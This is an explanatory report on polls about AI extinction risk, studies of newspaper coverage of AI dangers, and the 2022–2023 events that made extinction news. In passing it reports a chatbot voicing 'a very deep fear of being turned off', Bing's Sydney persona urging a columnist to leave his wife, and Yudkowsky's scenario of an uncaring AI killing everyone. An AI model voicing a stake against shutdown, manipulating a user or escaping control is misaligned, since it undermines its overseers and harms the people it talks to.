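More people were also concerned about AI ending the human race (46%) than about it ending for any reason (43%). These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about the first should also be concerned about the second. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one that includes it. The three-point gap could be chance, but YouGov found a similar one in 2026. In February and March, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race,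 and a month later, 45% were concerned that AI would.

### Agreeing that extinction should be a priority

Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement tends to be high because people can agree without thinking extinction is likely. Someone who put the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably want governments to make preventing it a priority. The 70% also comes from the AI Policy Institute's own announcement of the poll, and the institute was a new advocacy group. In the same poll, 76% said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, which is also easy to accept because "could eventually" covers even a remote possibility.

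Other polls that used the statement found less agreement. In Britain, Public First found that 48% agreed and 12% disagreed, while the other 40% took neither side. In a UK government survey of several countries, agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. Polls that make it easy to give a neutral answer usually record less agreement, so these figures don't show that Americans are more worried than Britons or Germans.

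Harvard undergraduates were much less likely than American voters to agree that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, 2024), 40% of the 326 students surveyed agreed. Half were worried about their job prospects, and the same share were worried that AI would increase economic inequality.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this 40% with the 70% of voters, but warns that the two surveys covered different kinds of people at different times and in different circumstances. The gap doesn't show that educated people worry less about extinction. Harvard students are not typical even of graduates, and in YouGov's polls, young people and people who said they knew a lot about AI were more concerned about extinction than others.

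### Who thinks of AI without prompting?

Unprompted answers are the best measure of how readily people think of a risk. The Existential Risk Observatory has run four surveys asking American adults to name three causes of human extinction, using about 300 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The share who named AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

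With samples this small, the difference between 12% and 15% could be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be chance. Otto, who published the results for the Observatory, called the method rough and said that the 24% was not very meaningful by itself. Some participants did not take the questions seriously, and some contradicted themselves. Otto was still confident that awareness was rising. People on Prolific may also hear about AI sooner than the rest of the public, which would inflate the percentages but not by itself explain the rise.

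Readers of Otto's post raised two objections to the question. It would miss anyone who knows about the danger but thinks three others are more likely. It also can't measure how likely people think extinction is, because someone who considers it nearly impossible still has three spaces to fill. Otto accepted both points but doubted they made much difference, since few people have three other serious extinction worries.

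In the series, the share who named AI unprompted doubled between April 2023 and the latest round, while concern about extinction in YouGov's polls ended up about where it had started. If both results are right, the danger became much more salient, but not many more people said they were concerned. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the series uses small Prolific samples and YouGov uses a different panel.

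A British survey allows a closer comparison between unprompted answers and choices from a list. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and weighted the answers to match the population. Only 9% named AI, about half the share who had chosen it from YouGov's list in 2023. Climate change, by contrast, was named by 58% unprompted and chosen by 38% from the list, partly because most people in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three answers, while those in YouGov's chose only about two. The extra answers should have raised AI's share too, so its lower share suggests that many people accept the danger when they see it on a list but don't think of it themselves.

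Rethink Priorities suggested another possible explanation, that people do think of AI but fear looking silly if they say so. Elsey and Moss had tested something similar in their American poll by asking respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said they thought so themselves. That could mean that some people hide their real view, or just that people are bad at guessing what others think.

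### Are these real opinions?

A common objection to polls about extinction is that most respondents have barely considered the subject, answer only because they were asked, and would answer differently if the question were slightly different. Such opinions are unlikely to affect how anyone votes. AI Impacts found that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue, even though most agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Elsey and Moss warned that the questions in their own poll might be measuring "pseudo-opinions".

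Two polls from early 2023 got such different answers on whether AI would do more good or harm that neither is a good guide to what people believe. Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. Elsey and Moss found that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. Elsey and Moss also offered more answer options, but they were not sure what had caused the difference.

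Answers about policy were more stable. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it cited the open letter calling for a pause, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. Elsey and Moss told respondents that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others didn't, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Support varied by ten points across these questions but was always at least twice as high as opposition.

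Elsey and Moss also found that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 21% opposed it. Monmouth had asked almost the same question in January 2023 and found that 55% were in favour and 41% were opposed. The rise may reflect three months of news about AI, or just the difference between the two samples.

The usual reply to the objection is that these answers are useful even from people who have hardly thought about AI. Most people have no settled view on most political subjects, and their first reaction gives some idea of how opinion may go if a subject becomes prominent. The answers on a pause and on regulation suggest that opinion on AI would favour caution. They also give politicians a reason to think that voters would not punish them for acting.

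This is reasonable but a weak basis for a forecast. People who have barely thought about a subject can change their minds in either direction, and a sentence of criticism in a questionnaire is much milder than a long campaign by companies or politicians. Elsey and Moss expected the public to welcome well-designed regulation but thought more extreme positions might have little mass appeal, partly because so many people also expected AI to do much good.

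## How did newspapers cover the dangers of AI?

Americans grew more concerned about AI between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and newspapers wrote far more about it in those months. Some researchers conclude that the press promoted AI, while others conclude that it spread panic. The best evidence comes from content analyses, and much of the disagreement arises because researchers studied different periods and places and used different counting methods.

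### How researchers count the news

For a content analysis, researchers choose outlets and dates, search for articles containing words such as "AI", and discard those that don't belong. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) retrieved 15,539 articles from 18 free news websites. They removed 132 that were not in English, 4,827 duplicates and 4,525 whose text never mentioned AI. That left 5,846 articles about AI and 209 that mentioned only ChatGPT.

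In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) wrote rules for coding 40 features of an article, such as whether it stressed the benefits or the drawbacks of AI and whom it quoted. They trained three graduate students to apply the rules, then checked whether the students agreed on a subset of the articles. Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The students generally scored above 0.80, which is high.

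Human coders are too slow for very large samples, so several recent studies use software. Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a theft. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into categories. They tested the model on 1,060 summaries that two of them had already sorted by hand with almost perfect agreement (an alpha of 0.97). The model put about 15% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category, so its percentages are approximate.

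### Before ChatGPT, doubts about whether AI worked

Newspapers wrote little about AI for most of the 2010s. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles with AI as a main subject in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They found very few before 2016, a peak in 2019, a decline, and then a surge in 2023. An earlier study of 3,098 articles in four American and British outlets, summarised by Ryazanov and colleagues, found that coverage fell after 2018 and that its tone slowly became more negative during the 2010s.

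Vicsek and colleagues coded all 208 articles centred on AI that the three newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT. Benefits dominated 46% of the articles and drawbacks 37%. Grand promises were rare, and disappointment with AI was more common. One *New York Times* article, for example, described how IBM's Watson system had fallen short of the company's ambitions.

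The most common complaint, in 53% of the 208 articles, was that AI did not work well enough. About a quarter raised problems of power and regulation, a quarter bias or inequality, and a fifth surveillance or privacy. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic.

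Newspaper coverage was cautious, but mainly about the companies' claims. Doubts about whether AI works as promised give readers little reason to fear it and may even reassure them, because a system that falls short of those promises is unlikely to be capable of taking over the world. Press criticism in 2021 was therefore not an early form of the press's alarm in 2023.

### What changed after ChatGPT

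Ryazanov and colleagues give the clearest picture of the change because they applied the same method to the same websites before and after it. They collected articles from sites including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, about six times as many, although they report a tenfold increase in the abstract. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller.

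The share of AI articles that used words related to danger, such as those for risks, warnings, weapons and crime, rose modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Newspapers also published many more articles about AI. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives roughly 300 articles with danger-related words in the six months before the release and 2,300 in the six months after. Someone who skimmed the general news would therefore have come across AI and danger together more than seven times as often.

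Danger words don't always mean that AI is the danger, since an article may describe software that detects fraud. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 sentences with danger words from before ChatGPT's release and 200 from after it. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences (31% by one count, 35% by the other) and about two-thirds of the later ones (64% and 67.5%). Much of the increase came from mentions of specific misuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Mentions of vague threats, such as unexplained "AI risks", also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences.

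The number of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people) rose from 15 to 100, but they made up about 1.9% of the coverage in both periods.

British headlines in early 2023 were more alarming. *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) covers 671 headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May, a period in which the monthly number rose from 38 to 195. The largest theme, "Impending Danger", accounted for 37% of the headlines, followed by neutral explanations of the technology at 26%. Only 13% described something good that AI could do.

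"Impending Danger" covered very different dangers, however. One example is a *Daily Mail* headline, "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", and another quotes Elon Musk on "annihilation". The 37% therefore doesn't measure how many headlines were about extinction. Roe and Perkins also sorted the headlines using their own judgment, which they acknowledged could introduce subtle bias.

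*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) examined 1,682 headlines from June 2022 to May 2023, drawn from one national and one regional newspaper in each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. After ChatGPT's release, the proportion of negative headlines rose by 59% and the proportion of positive ones fell by 26%, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

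Sanguinetti and Palomo thought "positive" and "negative" were poor categories because many headlines are neither. They instead built an index of "AI anxiety", which measures style as much as danger. It uses nine features that make AI seem like an independent and mysterious force. A headline scores higher if, for example, it has AI as its subject, uses a verb normally used for people, or contains a question about the future. It scores lower if it names real people and places.

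After ChatGPT's release, the index fell by 7% in the national newspapers and rose by 61% in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo argue that this happened because newspapers with little experience of AI suddenly had to cover it, and did so less carefully. This is plausible, and coverage did become more anxious, by 16% to 50%, in the three newspapers where it grew fastest.

But part of the 61% probably comes from a change in which regional papers supplied the headlines. *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish paper that had long covered AI through local stories, had the lowest anxiety score of the ten papers. By the study's figures, it supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT and about a third afterwards, so the regional average would have risen even if no newspaper had changed its style.

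These three studies all stop at the end of May 2023, just as the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction, so they do not include most of the coverage that followed.

### How much of the coverage was about extinction?

Allaham and colleagues cover a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024, and 27 countries, but they include only outlets that publish in English. Of the 42,853 articles about AI that they could download, 16,312 reported at least one harm or risk. The table shows what share of those 16,312 articles mentioned each kind of harm or risk. An article could count under more than one kind.

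| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

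Existential risk came far behind societal and legal risks. It appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the AI articles in the sample. Its share was highest in Europe and the Middle East (9%) and lowest in Africa. Outlets on the political right mentioned it somewhat more often than those on the left (9.1% against 6.8%), while those on the left paid more attention to the environment.

Allaham and colleagues could download only 26% of the articles they had identified. Many of the rest were behind paywalls, so the sample underrepresents subscription newspapers. It also combines nearly three years of coverage, so it can't show whether existential risk became more or less prominent. But these problems would have to be very large to account for the whole difference between 7% and 51%.

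The same team's second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. It adds little on how existential risk ranks because it groups extinction with ordinary unreliability under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". About 20% of the American articles mentioned a risk in this category, compared with 37% for socioeconomic and environmental harm and 31% for deliberate misuse.

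The second study found that, within the safety category, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about AI's failings, such as ChatGPT's weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones focused on mass harm and extinction. Their complaints about bias were almost opposite. Right-leaning outlets reported that AI favoured the left, while left-leaning outlets covered cases such as that of a pregnant Black woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

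The evidence for 2025 is a cruder keyword count. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for those with at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one word related to risk or uncertainty. These articles' share of everything the newspaper published rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the steepest rise after 2022.

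The one *Journal* article in 13 that contained both words was not necessarily about the dangers of AI. The words could be anywhere in the text, so the count could include an article about a chipmaker that mentioned the risk of a recession. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics, read the 20 most typical articles in each, and kept a topic if at least five of them discussed harm from AI. Four topics failed even this lenient test, including one in which none of the 20 articles discussed such harm. Much of the rise probably came from AI appearing more often in ordinary business news.

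Shen's results are also consistent with the low rank of existential risk in world news. The study matched the remaining topics to the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Allaham and colleagues had used in their second study. Ten of the 14 topics matched socioeconomic and environmental harm at least in part. None matched system safety, the category that includes extinction. The *Journal* published articles on extinction, including one about a "godfather of AI" who feared it, but they were too few, or too scattered, to form their own topic.

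### Whom journalists quoted

The case that the press promoted AI rests largely on where newspapers got their stories. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, summarises its research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In 2018 the institute found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were tied to a company's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found much the same, with very few critical voices.

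Vicsek and colleagues tested whether an article's tone was related to whom it quoted. They recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, either because they sold it or had developed it, at a company or a university. The first three rows of the table cover all 208 articles, so the articles in the last three rows are also counted in the first three.

| People quoted | Number of articles | Mostly about costs | Mostly about benefits |
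|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Nobody with a stake, or nobody at all | 41 | 71% | 12% |
| A former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| A politician or official | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| An activist | 8 | 88% | 13% |

The differences are very large, but the choice of sources may not have caused them. A journalist who covers a product launch will call the company, and one who covers a wrongful arrest will call a civil rights group, so the subject may determine both the sources and the tone. The newspaper also mattered. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in the *New York Times* still stressed the drawbacks, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*. In the *Times* articles, this was usually because the journalist added criticism.

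Companies remained prominent after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues found that words for leaders and their positions, such as "CEO", rose from 0.6% to 1.1% of all the labels their program assigned. They took this as a sign that executives and politicians had gained a larger role in the coverage, though they did not count who was quoted. By then, however, some executives were warning about AI, so coverage led by industry was no longer necessarily favourable to it. In 2023, a *Telegraph* headline quoted a "chatbot boss" as admitting that AI threatened "significant harm".

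### Promotion or panic?

Nielsen argues that coverage was generally led by industry and often uncritical. He contrasts this with the view of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who describes an "AI panic" in which journalists put claims about extinction ahead of present problems such as discrimination.

Much of this disagreement arises because Nielsen and Weiss-Blatt describe different years. Nielsen points out that most of the research he relies on predates the chatbot boom, including nearly all of the 30 studies in a review that found "largely positive evaluations" of AI. He also accepts that the British headlines of 2023 were closer to Weiss-Blatt's description. The doubling that Ryazanov and colleagues found in sentences where AI was the danger suggests that Nielsen and Weiss-Blatt could each be right about the period they describe.

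The choice of newspaper matters almost as much. Vicsek and colleagues found that, in the year before ChatGPT, benefits dominated in 58% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s articles on AI but only 29% of the *Washington Post*'s, where drawbacks dominated in half. Language may matter too. The three newspapers with the highest scores on Sanguinetti and Palomo's index were all in English (the *Manchester Evening News*, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*), so studies of the British and American press may overstate how anxious coverage was elsewhere. Political leaning explains less, at least in Britain, where Roe and Perkins found few significant differences between left-wing and right-wing newspapers.

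The effect of reading only headlines, rather than whole articles, is harder to judge. Sanguinetti and Palomo, like Roe and Perkins, read only headlines, some from the same months. They found more positive headlines than negative ones, even though editors write headlines to attract attention and might be expected to exaggerate danger. But the two studies covered different countries, and one used software to judge tone while the other relied on human readers. Sanguinetti and Palomo doubted that software could do this well, citing a *New York Times* headline on the question of who should control generative AI. None of these studies compared headlines with their articles, which would test the effect directly.

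Promotion and alarm can also appear in the same article. The headline that quoted Musk on "annihilation" was about his plan to launch a rival chatbot called TruthGPT. Roe and Perkins counted it as a warning of danger, but it would also count as a product announcement. A warning that AI could destroy humanity implies that AI is extremely powerful, which a company might want investors to believe. Vicsek and colleagues mention the term "doomsday hype" for such claims and recommend that future studies measure it.

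João Magalhães and Rik Smit thought neither label fitted. Their study, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, covered the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They found that journalists at all three presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common in all three newspapers. Magalhães argued that this sense of inevitability served the large technology companies. On this view, even a frightening article can help the industry if it leaves readers thinking that nothing can be done. Magalhães also argued that journalists should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the technology.

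Counting can't settle some of the dispute, because "hype" and "panic" both imply that coverage was out of proportion to the facts. Roe and Perkins called some headlines sensational partly because they thought the imminent destruction of society was not an accurate assessment of the risk. Someone who thought extinction was a serious possibility could consider the same headlines overdue.

The counts rule out the strongest versions of the claims that newspapers promoted AI and that extinction dominated their coverage. Leading American newspapers wrote more about AI's failures than about its grand promises in 2021 and 2022. In the years that followed, about 7% of the world news articles that reported harms from AI mentioned existential risk.

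That small share could still have influenced many people. All of these studies counted a front-page story the same as a short item that few people read, and none measured how many readers each article had.

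## How did human extinction become a news subject in 2022 and 2023?

Few newspaper articles about AI mentioned human extinction, even in 2023. But by that summer, a reporter had asked the White House about it and the British prime minister had told the public that his government was looking into it. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom had already put the argument that AI could cause extinction in the newspapers in 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, soon to be its bluntest advocate in the press, had been making it for about twenty years. Between June 2022 and May 2023, reporters got new material to work with.

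### The engineer who thought a chatbot could feel

The first of these stories was *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), published in the *Washington Post* on 11 June. It reported that the engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed Google's LaMDA system was sentient. LaMDA generated conversation after training on trillions of words from the internet. Lemoine had begun chatting with it the previous autumn to test whether it used hateful or discriminatory language. When he asked what it was afraid of, it produced an answer about "a very deep fear of being turned off". He sent the conversations to Google executives in April. They rejected his claim, and Google later put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules.

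Tiku also asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine explained that Tiku had treated it like a robot, so it had given the answer she wanted. His explanation weakens his own case, because a system that matches its answers to the questioner would have done the same with him.

Almost all AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong, Kahn (2022) reported two days later in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*. Google had fired him by the end of July, according to Prater (2022) in *Google's AI chatbot*.

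Lemoine gave reporters a named source inside a famous company and a transcript that readers could follow without technical knowledge. But reporters had no expert who agreed with him, and readers could not test his claim because Google had not released LaMDA to the public. The story also wasn't about danger. In his last message to colleagues, Lemoine called LaMDA "a sweet kid who just wants to help the world". *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a critical account of the alarm, says that people already knew Lemoine's story when they first tried ChatGPT. That is plausible, but nobody measured how many of them remembered it.

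### A product that anyone could try

ChatGPT had over a million users within days of its release in November 2022. The Columbia Journalism Review counted online and television coverage and found that it rose sharply only in January and February 2023. In those months, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, Google announced a rival called Bard, and the website BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to produce content. Television stations, led by the business channel CNBC, began to run stories almost daily. Coverage of chatbots focused on companies and products before it turned to danger.

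Because the product was public, reporters no longer depended on a company or a whistleblower to describe what AI could do, and readers could compare a report with their own experience. Jenna Burrell, research director of the institute Data & Society, suggested that the chatbots also received so much coverage because they directly affected journalists' own work.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, conducted the best-known test in February 2023. For about two hours he pressed the Bing chatbot to talk about its hidden wishes. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper published the transcript under a headline that quoted the chatbot as saying it wanted to be alive. Within days Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

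The transcript is poor evidence that the chatbot wanted anything, because a program that continues a conversation in a likely way can play a sinister character when the user steers it there. Burrell criticised the story for attributing thought to a tool. The transcript is better evidence that one of the world's largest companies had released a system without knowing how it would behave. Roose's story had the same appeal as Lemoine's, but this time ordinary users already had access to the chatbot.

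Fear was soon common even in sober publications. For *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, Pedersen (2024) collected articles that mentioned ChatGPT in the Canadian *Globe and Mail* and in *The Economist* up to 20 May 2023. Of the 55 that touched on education, 19 contained a theme Pedersen labelled "Vulnerability, Fear, and Existential Risk", 17 of them from the *Globe and Mail*. The label covers much more than extinction.

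### The letter asking for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, which was more capable than its earlier models, in mid-March 2023. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It also called for governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, while other AI research could continue.

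The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Other signatories included Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, and a few researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the institute later listed 31,810.

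The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared the letter online before its planned release, and that people had maliciously added false names. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, these included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping.

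The letter does not contain the word "extinction." Its most alarming question is whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them, but the questions just before it are about propaganda and lost jobs. Covering several dangers probably made the letter easier to sign, and it let journalists choose which one to put in the headline.

Several well-known people refused to sign, for opposite reasons. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. In May he told the US Senate that the company had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI's plans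 fit the letter's request, but Altman did not commit the company to a pause.

Four researchers whose paper the letter cited were much more hostile. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the letter focused on imaginary minds and ignored harms that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They were also dismayed by the letter's favourable media coverage. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported a complaint from one of the four, Margaret Mitchell, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute replied that a limit could be set by the amount of computation used in training.

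The letter gave reporters an event to cover. Because it made a demand with a deadline, they could interview supporters and opponents and ask officials whether they would meet it. This gave them more to follow up than a warning that AI may one day be dangerous.

### "Literally everyone on Earth will die"

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were too modest, and explained why in TIME on 29 March. He argued that a laboratory could build an AI much cleverer than people without noticing. He said no one knew how to make such an AI care about human beings, and an AI that did not care would use the matter in their bodies for something else. Scientists normally learn from failed first attempts, but he believed the first failure here would kill everyone. He wanted governments to halt large training runs worldwide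 and indefinitely, and to bomb illegal data centres if necessary to enforce the halt. Some readers thought he had called for nuclear strikes, and he later added a note saying he had not.

A mass-market magazine published a plain-language prediction of human extinction. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) described it as unusually arresting.

The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News, identified in Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (2023), raised the subject at a White House briefing. He first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as "one thousand of the world's smartest people" wanted (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). He then read out Yudkowsky's words about everyone on Earth dying and asked Jean-Pierre if she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre.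 "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She replied that the administration had a comprehensive process in place.

Doocy introduced the subject with the letter and its many signatories before he quoted the man who thought everyone would die. The letter had made the more extreme view easier to raise, but the laughter suggests that it was still hard to raise seriously.

### Hinton leaves Google

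Reporters soon had a more authoritative source in Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 he and two of his students at the University of Toronto had created technology that became the foundation of today's AI systems. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, and journalists often called him the "godfather of AI". On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely. Metz (2023) wrote in *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* that Hinton had not signed the pause letter and had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

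Hinton, a prominent scientist aged 75, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that he regretted his work, and Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. His interviews gave readers a real example of a story they knew from *Frankenstein*, in which an inventor regrets his creation.

Much of what Hinton told the *New York Times* was about misuse by "bad actors". Other outlets led with the deadlier possibility, and the Columbia Journalism Review collected one headline in which he warned that AI could kill humans. Hinton did not accuse Google, and *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* notes that he soon added on Twitter that the company had acted responsibly.

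### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center wanted to open up discussion and show worried experts and public figures that many others shared their concern. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed when The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Pollsters later put the sentence to the public.

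Several of the most important people who had stayed out of the pause letter signed this time.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |
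| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Did not sign | Did not sign |

CIO Dive reported that other signatories included Microsoft's chief technology officer, but nobody from Amazon or its partner Hugging Face. LeCun called such fears "preposterously ridiculous".

Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking nuance, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on AI's dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement he signed was hardly more nuanced. But the statement required nothing of him, so OpenAI could keep training models without breaking its word. This made the statement weaker as policy but more newsworthy, because the people building the technology could now be quoted as saying that it might end humanity.

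Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said it chose the word "extinction" because "existential risk" could mean many things to different people. Many signatories were also worried about other dangers.

The signatories had only asked for the risk of extinction from AI to have priority, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and made a claim about the size of the risk, describing it as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

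### How commentators explained it at the time

Two weeks after the statement, MIT Technology Review published *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven's early attempt to explain the change. Heaven wrote that alarm about AI had followed excitement about it before, but this time the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme, had moved. The magazine's newsletter, which OODA Loop reprinted, joked that in six months the conversation had gone from chatbots that wrote sea shanties to human extinction.

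Heaven's interviewees gave different reasons for the spread of the fear. Burrell thought the worried voices had become too loud to ignore. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw no more evidence for the danger than there had been in 1950 and thought the fear spread because people enjoy being frightened. "Ghost stories are contagious," she said. Low (2023), who reposted the article on a business blog, blamed the technology industry's record, arguing that people had heard too many promises of progress that mainly enriched a few founders and were ready to believe the worst of the next one.

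Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, told the Columbia Journalism Review that falling advertising revenue and smaller newsrooms pushed editors to cover every angle of a popular subject, including the sensational ones. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute said that coverage of a new technology usually splits into visions of utopia and catastrophe, then calms down some months later.

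Most of these explanations help to explain why frightening stories spread, but they would fit earlier years just as well. In 2014 such stories already spread easily and newsrooms were already short of money. The sequence of events better explains why this story spread in 2023, because each step made the next one easier. ChatGPT made OpenAI's chief executive famous enough for his fears to be news. The speed of progress helped to persuade Hinton to speak out, and his example made it less embarrassing for other scientists to agree. The Center then gave scientists and executives a statement short and undemanding enough for them to sign together. After that, a journalist who thought extinction far-fetched could still report accurately that the heads of three leading AI companies had warned of it.

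### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

Government attention completed the change, since political reporters cover what heads of government say, whatever the reporters think of the subject. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, shortly before they signed the statement. After it appeared, he acknowledged that reports of an existential risk would worry people. YouGov quoted him as saying he wanted them "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". Two months earlier, on the day Yudkowsky's article appeared, his government had promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" on AI, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023).

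In June Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. In an October speech, he said that humanity could, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. By then the subject had also reached the White House and the European Parliament (Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). In a June editorial, however, the scientific journal *Nature* had told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

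The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. Company heads and researchers joined officials from 28 countries, including the United States and China. The governments signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable systems but did not use the word "extinction". Sunak also interviewed Musk on stage in London, which gave broadcasters footage to use.

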